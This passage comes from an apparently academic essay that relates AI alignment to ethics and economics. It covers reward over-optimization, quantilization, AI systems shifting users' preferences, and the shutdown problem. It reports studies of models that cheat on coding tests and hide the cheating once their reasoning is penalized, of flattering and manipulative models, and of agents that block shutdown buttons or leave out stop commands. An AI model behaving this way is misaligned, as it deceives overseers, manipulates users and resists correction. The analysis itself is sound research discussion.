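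The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. People's values are related, so anyone who knows that a blackout on Monday would be bad can work out what to think about one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but their proof that the number stays just as large covers only the case where each action's result is certain and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. The result is therefore a much bigger problem for a designer who has to list safe outcomes than for a machine that has learned general concepts such as danger.

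### Experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI published the standard experiment on over-optimized reward models in 2022. They could not ask people to judge every answer a language model might produce, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against each smaller one, and checked the results with the large one.

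One of their methods was to have the language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The small model's score kept rising as *n* grew. The large model's score rose and then fell, roughly as

*d* × (α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing among 10 answers gives a true score of about 0.83, and choosing among 150 gives the maximum, which is 1. Choosing among 10,000 gives 0.81, slightly worse than choosing among 10. Larger reward models generally allowed more optimization before the true score fell.

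The curve resembles the school's, and this time it came from measurements. But it shows only how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and the larger model may share some of the smaller one's mistakes. If both had learned to score confident answers higher, the experiment would not have detected this.

In April 2025 something similar happened to a product used by millions of people. OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the main reward that kept flattery in check. Its tests had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

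A check added to the reward can become a proxy too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests by making the program quit before the tests ran. The model often stated this plan in its written reasoning, so the researchers penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating. After heavy training with this penalty, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it.

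*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies the problem in a simple simulated world where the true goal is known. An agent trained only on a proxy for cleaning found two ways to game it without any hint. When the researchers added a penalty aimed at those two tricks, the final agent no longer used them and recovered much of its real performance. This result is encouraging for small worlds, where researchers can find all the tricks that matter, but it doesn't resolve Marklund and colleagues' worry about large ones.

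Optimization can also spoil the measurements that researchers use to judge a machine. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above eight hours, and 40% if cheating counts as failure, which puts it below. Excluding the three cheating attempts gives 57%, but doesn't show whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. The scorer has to decide what the test is supposed to measure, a decision that never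 comes up in an ordinary exam with honest candidates.

### Choosing from the top tenth

If the trouble comes from maximizing, one remedy is to maximize less. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly mild conditions, however little a designer can communicate about her values, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount is better than not optimizing. The theorem doesn't specify the right amount.

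Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, had proposed a more definite rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A machine that follows it, which Taylor called a quantilizer, starts with a distribution of actions that we more or less trust, such as the actions a person might take in the situation. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top 10%, weighting each action by its probability in the original distribution.

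The employer could use the same method by picking at random from the top 1,000 of her 10,000 applicants. About ten of those 1,000 will be cheats, so she has about a 1% chance of hiring one. The person she hires will have an ability of about 1.2 on average, compared with 0 if she hires the top scorer.

Taylor's guarantee holds because choosing from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. So if that distribution has some expected harm that the proxy ignores, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times as high. A maximizer has no such limit, because it can turn a one-in-a-million action into a certainty.

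The guarantee depends on the starting distribution. As *When to use quantilization* explains, a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but she must not leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. The risk also multiplies over repeated choices. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the machine makes each ten times as likely, the disaster becomes a thousand times as likely.

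*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, but asks where a trusted heap would come from. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers when it improves itself or makes new agents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the method because it makes the machine less capable at everything it does, including harmless work.

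### Slote's hotel manager

Philosophers had also defended doing less than the best. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough, and Michael Slote brought the idea into ethics in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside late at night and gives them a free cabin that suits them. Slote thought the manager did nothing wrong by not going through the whole list to find the best cabin.

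Slote and Taylor stop short of the maximum for different reasons. Slote argues that a good enough result can be enough, even if the manager knows for certain which cabin is best. Taylor's machine stops short only because its ranking may be wrong. Slote's rule also doesn't protect against a faulty ranking, since a satisficing machine may take any action that scores above its threshold, including the disastrous one at the top. MIRI notes that building a maximizer could be an excellent way to satisfice.

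G. E. Moore came closer to Taylor in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that a person should keep to rules that are generally useful and generally observed, even when breaking one seems likely to do more good. Exceptions exist, but someone who thinks he has found one is probably mistaken. Like Taylor, Moore distrusted an unusual action because a fallible calculation had ranked it best, and he relied on what people normally do as a safeguard. He did not ask how the risk of error grows with the number of actions someone considers. He would give the same advice to an employer with ten applicants as to one with 10,000, though the second faces a far greater risk.

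### The economists' version

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. This became Goodhart's law, usually stated as: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell said much the same in 1976 about social statistics, including school test scores.

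Decision analysts had also explained why choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and someone estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect it to fall short by that amount. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They proposed adjusting the estimates before choosing, just as the formula for the applicants turns a score of 4 into a prediction of 2.

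In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays its teachers by test results, for example, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell openly build on this tradition in economics. They describe their own model as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal).

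The philosopher Travis LaCroix takes the comparison furthest. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), he called the two problems structurally equivalent. One of his examples is an online grocer who wants to get rid of food that is about to expire, while the customer wants fresh food and can't see what goes into the bag. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), he says misalignment can arise from the objective, from what people can't find out about the system, or from disagreement over whose interests it should serve, and he concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance.

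His example of a bad objective doesn't need a powerful optimizer. A police force wants to reduce crime, so it uses software that analyses arrest records to predict where crime will happen. But arrests partly measure where the police have been. Following the predictions, the force sends more officers to neighbourhoods it already policed heavily. They make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

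LaCroix does see a difference between people and machines. In the standard economic model, a conflict of aims is not enough to cause a problem, because a principal who knows everything her agent knows can write a contract that makes him do what she wants, even if he would rather do something else. LaCroix thinks a wrong objective can be enough in a machine, because a machine has no values of its own, only the proxy. This overstates the difference, since a designer who could foresee everything her machine would do could also correct its reward before switching it on.

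He also argues that nobody can measure misalignment when the goal is complex enough, because anyone who could measure it reliably would use that measure to build a better proxy. He is right about a complete measure, but people can often recognize a failure they can't measure, like the testers who thought the new GPT-4o was slightly off.

The economists' work weakens the claim that alignment writers discovered a new question. Economists had already asked what happens to a measure when it is used as a target, and Holmström and Milgrom had shown mathematically that the best response can be to weaken the incentive. Within ethics, though, the question is a descendant of an older one. Bales would be satisfied with a rule of thumb that has worked well so far, but such a rule can fail once a machine searches far beyond the cases in which it worked. An answer that is robust to optimization has to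 specify how hard the machine should pursue the rule and how people will notice when it has gone too far.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed salary, shows most clearly what the alignment version of the problem adds to the economic one. A fixed salary works for teachers because most of them will teach reasonably well without a bonus, from habit, pride or affection for their pupils. A machine whose only goal is its reward has no such motives, so if the reward is the same whatever it does, it has no reason to avoid even the worst actions. Taylor's starting distribution supplies what the economists could take for granted in a worker, a tendency to behave in ordinary ways without a reward for doing better.

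## Value change: whose preferences count when the system can alter them

A machine rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by giving them more of what they want, or by changing them so that they want what it can easily provide. Even if it measured each person's satisfaction perfectly instead of relying on a proxy, it could still raise that satisfaction by replacing a taste that is hard to satisfy with an easier one. Whether that helps the person or wrongs them depends on whether we judge by the preferences they had before the change or the ones they have after it.

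### The poet and the landowner

Moral philosophers had considered people whose desires change on their own. In 1979 Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster, but has lost all interest in roller coasters by then. If his good consisted in satisfying as many of his desires as possible, the boy's wish would give the man a reason to ride. Brandt found this hard to believe. He argued that an instruction to satisfy someone's desires as fully as possible has no clear meaning when the desires keep changing.

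In 1984 Derek Parfit described a man who, when young, wanted most of all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. Now he is older and doesn't care about writing poems, and Parfit held that he has no reason to write any. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for this conclusion. He also examines an argument that the conclusion would commit Parfit to a stranger view, that nothing that happens after our deaths can matter through its effect on our desires. He finds that this argument rests on an equivocation.

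Another of Parfit's characters is a young Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. If he does ask in middle age, she must choose between what his younger self wanted and what he wants now.

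Prudence means looking after one's own good, but Bricker points out in *Prudence* that a person's concepts of the good at different times may conflict radically. The conflict is sharper when the choice determines what the person will want. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would feel about marriage if she stayed single is irrelevant. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable.

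L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some choices, such as whether to have a child, leave us unable to compare the options. A childless woman can't know what having a child would be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about, so neither her guesses about the future nor her present values seem a sound basis for deciding.

Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposed that a person should use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. The post *Choosing for changing selves I* compares the person to a collective whose present member holds the power to decide and will soon hand it on. The present self may count her own values a bit more heavily, but she owes something to the selves who will live with the result, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for her.

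### Sour grapes

People's preferences can also change without their choosing it. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to ask why a society should aim to give people what they want if they have stopped wanting what they can't get. A planner who counts only frustrated desires would be as pleased with a fox that gave up on grapes as with one that ate them.

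Amartya Sen discussed a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. He thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were healthier.

Economists argued about wants that the market creates. John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in 1958 that if producers use advertising to create the wants they satisfy, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that anyone is better off. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that hardly anybody would want novels or symphonies if other people hadn't first produced them, and that this doesn't make the desire for them unimportant. Many of their colleagues avoided the subject. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker recommended treating tastes as fixed and explaining changes in behaviour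 by changes in prices and incomes.

### Ten weeks of evenings

Much of the work on alignment has treated preferences as fixed too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when a machine trained on that assumption interacts with people whose preferences change. Their opening example resembles the Russian's promise. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order a burger.

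Carroll and colleagues modify the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts step by step. In the usual version, the world is in some state *s*, the machine takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores the step. The modified version adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers everything about them that affects how they judge what happens. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the machine's actions can change *θ* as well as *s*. The same step can therefore get different scores depending on whether it is judged by the person's earlier or later reward function.

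Suppose a retired man spends his evenings reading novels, and a recommendation service can influence him for ten weeks. If the service leaves him alone, each week is worth 1 to him. It could instead use the first week to get him hooked on angry political videos, which makes that week worth 0 by both his old and his new preferences. He then watches the videos for the other nine weeks and values each of them at 3, though before the change he would have valued each at −1.

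| Whose judgement counts | Leave him alone | Change him | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial self | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × (−1) = −9 | Leave him alone |
| His final self | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 3 = 27 | Change him |
| His self at each moment | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 3 = 27 | Change him |

The bottom row is the sum of *R*_θ over the ten weeks, with *θ* updated each week. This standard rewards the service for changing the man, though it sounds the most respectful of the three because it always uses the preferences he has at the time, and it comes close to Bykvist's advice about marriage. The final self's standard gives the same total here but can be even more permissive. If the service could make the man look back on ten miserable weeks as wonderful, his final self would give it the highest score for all ten.

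Carroll and colleagues prove the result more generally, for a person with two possible sets of preferences and an action that moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the second set allows more satisfaction per period in the long run, a machine that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, and looks far enough ahead, will make the change. In the example, looking two weeks ahead is enough, because changing the man scores 3 and leaving him alone scores 2. If the persuasion took seven weeks, only three would remain for the videos, and leaving him with his novels would score higher, 10 to 9.

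These standards can be matched to real training methods under simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender system to collect clicks over time uses the user's preferences at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at that point. Training a language model on people's rankings is closer to using their final preferences, because they rank an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

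### Why not ask the person at the start?

Under the standard in the top row of the table, the machine is judged only by the man's initial values, so it gains nothing by changing them to make him easier to please. But if he is already hooked on the videos when the service arrives, the same standard requires the machine to keep him hooked, and to win him back if he drifts towards novels. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry about whole societies, where a system that holds people to their past preferences will become outdated as generations and circumstances change.

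The initial self can also demand a change that the later self will hate. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man called Derek longs to write poetry but would dislike the life if he had it. A machine that served only his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though his new values would count each period as a loss of 10.

They tried several other standards, each of which would protect the man with the novels but has a fault of its own:

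- *Judge by the selves he would have had without the machine.* This allows for ordinary growth but gives no credit for helping him improve on it, and it would still make Derek a poet.
- *Forbid the machine to alter his preferences at all.* In most of their examples, the machine can then do nothing.
- *Look only one step ahead.* This stops the service, because the week of persuasion costs 1 and brings nothing yet. But it permits clickbait, which gets a click today and destroys the user's trust later.
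- *Choose one set of values as the correct one.* Coherent extrapolated volition belongs here, and someone still has to say which values are correct.

Carroll and colleagues argue that writing a single reward function does not avoid the choice, even if the function treats the man's preferences as a fact about the world, like the weather. It would still have to specify which self's preferences to use in scoring each evening. If it uses the preferences he has that evening, it is the same as the bottom row of the table.

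We can't settle the matter with the numbers either. Suppose the man spends his evenings drinking alone, and the service could talk him into joining a choir. A week of drinking is worth 1 by his present values, and a week of singing is worth −1. Once he has joined, a week of singing is worth 3. The table is the same, but now most of us would want the service to change him. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that they could make the influence in one of their examples look sinister or kind by changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same.

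The table leaves out, among other things, how the change happens. The man may accept a new enthusiasm that came from honest conversation but resent one that came from a trick. In the model, he can rate evenings but cannot directly rate the process that altered his ratings, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art until they can appreciate it. They think a machine would need to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and that nobody has a clear account of the difference.

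Pettigrew's weights would give a definite answer. Suppose the changed man thinks a week of novels is worth 0. If *w* is the weight of the old self and 1 − *w* that of the new one, then

- leaving him alone scores 10*w*
- changing him scores 27(1 − *w*) − 9*w*

These are equal when *w* is about 0.59, so the old self needs more than about 59% of the weight to keep his novels. But the service may also be able to choose how strong the new desire is. If it could make him value a week of videos at 30, the old self would need 93% of the weight. Pettigrew wrote for people weighing up the selves they might become, who usually can't strengthen one self's desires to change the outcome.

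### The child who picks a parent

A machine can also interfere with how it learns what people want, without changing what they want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study machines that learn their goal while pursuing it. They compare such a machine to a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treat the answer as final. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

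A child who asks a parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. If the parents agree, the child can only discover what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* when the learner can push it, on average, towards a goal it finds easier.

Such a learner may accept a loss that leaves it worse off under every one of its possible goals. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 the father's answer would give. Yet that loss leaves the child with 9 instead of 10 if banking is the right goal, and with 0 instead of 1 if medicine is.

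A system that learns its goal by asking people may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues built a small simulated world in which an agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and lost 0.1 for each step. It could ask either of two parents which career to value, and in one version both would say "doctor". Until it asked, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so taking the money was worth half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. The trained agent went straight for the money without asking either parent, which scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

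Preventing the learner from favouring one answer on average isn't enough. Suppose a chess program plays White if a coin lands heads and Black if it lands tails, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making its opponent win. Its goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process isn't riggable. But the program will make the change, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

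Their remedy is to define the goal by something the learner can't control. A machine told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope during the next hour can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead whatever would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on. But then people can't correct the goal as they go. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

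### Feeds and chatbots

There is some evidence that deployed systems change what people think and want. In a 2023 experiment on the social network X, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues had nearly 5,000 American users spend seven weeks with either the algorithmic feed, which selects posts for them, or a chronological one. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative, including their views on which policies mattered most. Their party loyalties didn't change measurably.

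Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. It had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was gone. This looks a little like lock-in, although the experiment measured opinions on current issues, not basic values. The experiment also doesn't show that the shift in opinion helped X's algorithm. The shift may have been a side effect of showing people posts that held their attention.

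Research on flattery comes closer to showing an incentive. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then had people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. Those given a flattering model came away surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were keener to use it again, so a developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for making people more stubborn.

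In a 2025 paper, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tried that kind of training on simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Nobody has shown that a system in public use learned to do this, and an average over all its users might not reveal it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It compares the preferences a person develops while using the system with those they would have developed under some baseline, then caps both the total gap and the gap at each step. The cap on the total matters because daily shifts too small to notice can add up over a year.

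In the X experiment, the measured effect depended heavily on the baseline. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed their opinions compared with those who didn't switch, but people who kept the algorithmic feed hardly differed from those who gave it up. A cap on the size of a change also doesn't distinguish the choir from the angry videos, so someone still has to judge which changes leave a person worse off.

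### Advertisers, parents and governments

A critic can say that people were shaping each other's preferences long before machines did. Advertisers create tastes and then sell products to satisfy them. Parents shape what their children value, and feel they have succeeded if the children grow up content. Governments influence the voters who will judge them. After the East German uprising of 1953, Bertolt Brecht wrote a poem suggesting that the government, having lost confidence in the people, should dissolve them and elect another. Carroll and colleagues themselves list advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education as established ways of influencing people.

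Each of these differs from the machine in the example. An advertiser wants money, and nobody expects him to act on his customers' behalf. A parent does act on her daughter's behalf, but she has her own ideas about a good life. She would keep her daughter away from slot machines even if they would make the girl content forever. A government that depends on public approval is more like the machine, though its ministers also have convictions, and a free press and an opposition compete with it for influence over voters.

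The service with the table is guided only by the man's preferences. Designers may build a machine this way deliberately, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of a good life on anyone. But deferring to people's preferences protects them from being overruled only if those preferences are independent of the machine. A machine that can choose which preferences it will later satisfy is no longer deferring to anybody. Few real systems are guided by preferences alone. Developers also train language models to avoid manipulation, and a model that has learned what manipulation is has a standard besides the user's approval.

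Academic philosophers had nevertheless considered almost exactly this chooser. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined telling you that he is about to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, but he will give you all you need, so you can satisfy the desire at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. On the view that a life goes better the more its desires are satisfied, Parfit has done you a great favour, but he expected hardly anyone to agree.

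His alternative was to count only global desires, which concern a person's whole life or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however reliable the supply, so the injections don't benefit them. This is a good answer for the drug, because it adds a craving without changing how the person views their life.

Parfit's theory fails if the AI can also influence global desires, meaning a person's desires about their whole life. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob never wants to see conspiracy material, even if he comes to believe it, and afterwards he always wants to see it, even if he stops believing it. Both desires are about his whole life, and Parfit's theory gives no way to choose between them. If each step is instead scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the AI loses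 100 points for the first step and gains 100 for each later one, so its total is positive by the third.

Philosophers who write about nudges, the small changes by which institutions steer people's choices, had reached this problem by 2022. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Pettigrew objected that a nudge might change how the person judges, and suggested that they should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend his condition to machines that act over many steps, so that every version of the person the machine could bring about must rate the machine's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing.

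The extension gives a veto to people who may never exist. If the service could turn the man into someone who hates all help, that possible self could forbid it to recommend a novel. Pettigrew's own test avoids this because it counts only the preferences of the selves before and after a particular nudge. But it would also rule out nudging the man who drinks alone toward the choir, because he doesn't want to join one.

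The question of whose preferences count is therefore an old one. Parfit asked it about a benefactor who creates the desires he satisfies. Alignment writers ask a later version of his question, because his answer fails when the benefactor can choose among whole outlooks for a person. Repairing it requires saying which of the person's selves count and what would have happened without the system. Those additions can decide whether the system leads someone to spend his evenings with novels or with angry videos.

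## Corrigibility and shutdown: a candidate for a question ethics had not asked

People can switch off a machine if they dislike what it is doing, unless it prevents them. In October 2014 MIRI announced a paper on what it called "a new problem area", designing machines that cooperate with people who want to correct them. The claim that the problem was new is more plausible here than for idealized preference or moral reference, because moral philosophers had seldom discussed an agent whose makers could choose its goals.

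### Letting people correct the machine

The paper's word for this cooperation was corrigibility. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define it, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
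- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least it reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

They began with a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the task as designing a powerful agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
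2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to. This is a weaker requirement than corrigibility, since a shutdownable agent need not repair a broken shutdown button or let anyone rewrite its goals. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is shutdownable because it has no information that anyone could switch it off. The problem arises when an agent has that information and can interfere with the button.

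### Why a machine would block the button

Suppose a machine's utility is 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is shut down first. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the machine can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility.

- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

A machine can block its shutdown button without fearing death or disliking its programmers. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a machine sent to fetch coffee might block the button because it can't finish the errand once it is switched off.

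An obvious remedy is to make shutdown worth something to the machine. If shutdown is worth *s*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + *s*/2. Blocking the button is still worth 9, and pressing it is worth *s* − 1, because interfering subtracts 1. The machine leaves the button alone if *s* is between 8 and 12. Below 8 it blocks the button, and above 12 it presses it. If interfering subtracts only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2.

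Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. They pointed out that the second can also be very dangerous, because a machine whose goals favor shutdown but that can't reach the button has an incentive to behave badly until someone presses it.

### Compensating the machine

The value the designer assigns to shutdown has to change with the machine's prospects. If it stays at 10 and the machine later finds that its task is worth 30, the machine again has a reason to block the button.

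Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a method for this. He imagined a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal, and asked what would follow if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues analyse a version with two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutdown. If someone presses the button, the machine gets the shutdown value plus

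compensation = expected value of work if nobody presses − expected shutdown value if someone does.

In the example, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. Both branches are now worth 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. The machine won't give up any utility to change the chance of shutdown. It will still shut down when someone presses the button, because by then it can't change the compensation and can only maximize the shutdown function.

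But the same compensation removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop on command would reduce the machine's utility by 0.1. The designers value a shutdown at 0 if the machinery stops and at −1,000 if it keeps going.

| | Work, if nobody presses | Shutdown value, if someone presses | Compensation | Total, if someone presses |
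|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The machine leaves out the stop command. The designers included a heavy penalty for runaway machinery, but the compensation fully offsets it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as part of the goal, but this kind of compensation doesn't create that preference.

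The formula can also lead the machine to press its own shutdown button. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, where the outcome is worth 10, and the formula would also give the machine 10 when the button is pressed. The machine therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected value to 10 without affecting the coin.

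Soares and colleagues compare this to a policy of "managing the news", a phrase David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize a rival decision theory. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, but expected the missing stop command to be harder to fix.

They also disliked the idea of adding penalties for interference. A machine with a motive to interfere would look for methods the penalty didn't cover, and they thought it unwise to build a machine that searches for ways to defeat its makers, even if the search is likely to fail. If a toaster's design burns the bread, they wrote, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element. They wanted a machine with no motive to interfere.

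It is also unclear how much priority such a machine should give to keeping the button working. If it must protect the button above everything else, it may use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Shutting down is also hard to define for a machine in the middle of a building project, since stopping every crane at once could hurt someone.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues had studied agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents.

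According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. This applies when the agent gives up nothing by interfering. The theorem also has six conditions. The agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and care only about the results of interfering with the button, not about having interfered. The other three conditions require its preferences to be orderly, so that, for example, they don't go in a circle or depend on which other options are available.

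The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem implies that this is unlikely for a useful agent. The theorem's main condition is completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The agent's preferences must again not be circular or depend on what other options are available.

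Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts in a run of either length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. Then it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one, because 4 is better than 3. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of short and long runs, the agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it will prefer one run to the other, and so, by the first theorem, it will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

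The third theorem shows that, under conditions that again include completeness, a patient agent will make sacrifices to interfere with its shutdown. Patience here means willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires only modest patience. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more.

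An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can use the conditions as a list of possible solutions. Utility indifference, for instance, violates one by making preferences depend on the available options. Training a machine to dislike interfering with the button violates the condition that only results matter. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident such a dislike would cover every kind of interference or outweigh a great opportunity. He went through the conditions and found no clear way to keep a useful agent shutdownable by making it violate one of them.

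Thornley calls this kind of work "constructive decision theory". Decision theorists have traditionally described how people choose or argued about how a rational person would choose. Constructive decision theorists ask how we want artificial agents to choose and how to make agents that choose that way. Thornley concedes that the shutdown problem is "not so much a philosophical problem as it is an engineering problem", but he thinks philosophers can help because they are experienced at stating conditions on preferences and proving what follows.

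### A request is also information

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the first theorem describes only what an agent would do about the button when nobody has asked it to shut down, and that asking may change what the agent wants. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when he tells it to.

A shutdown request could change the machine's estimate of what will happen if it carries on. Suppose the request convinces the machine that its work has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Blocking the button is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −2, so the machine accepts shutdown, which is worth 0. But if the request raises its estimate only to 5%, blocking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 3.5, and it blocks the button. So the machine defers only while it thinks the programmers may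 know something it doesn't.

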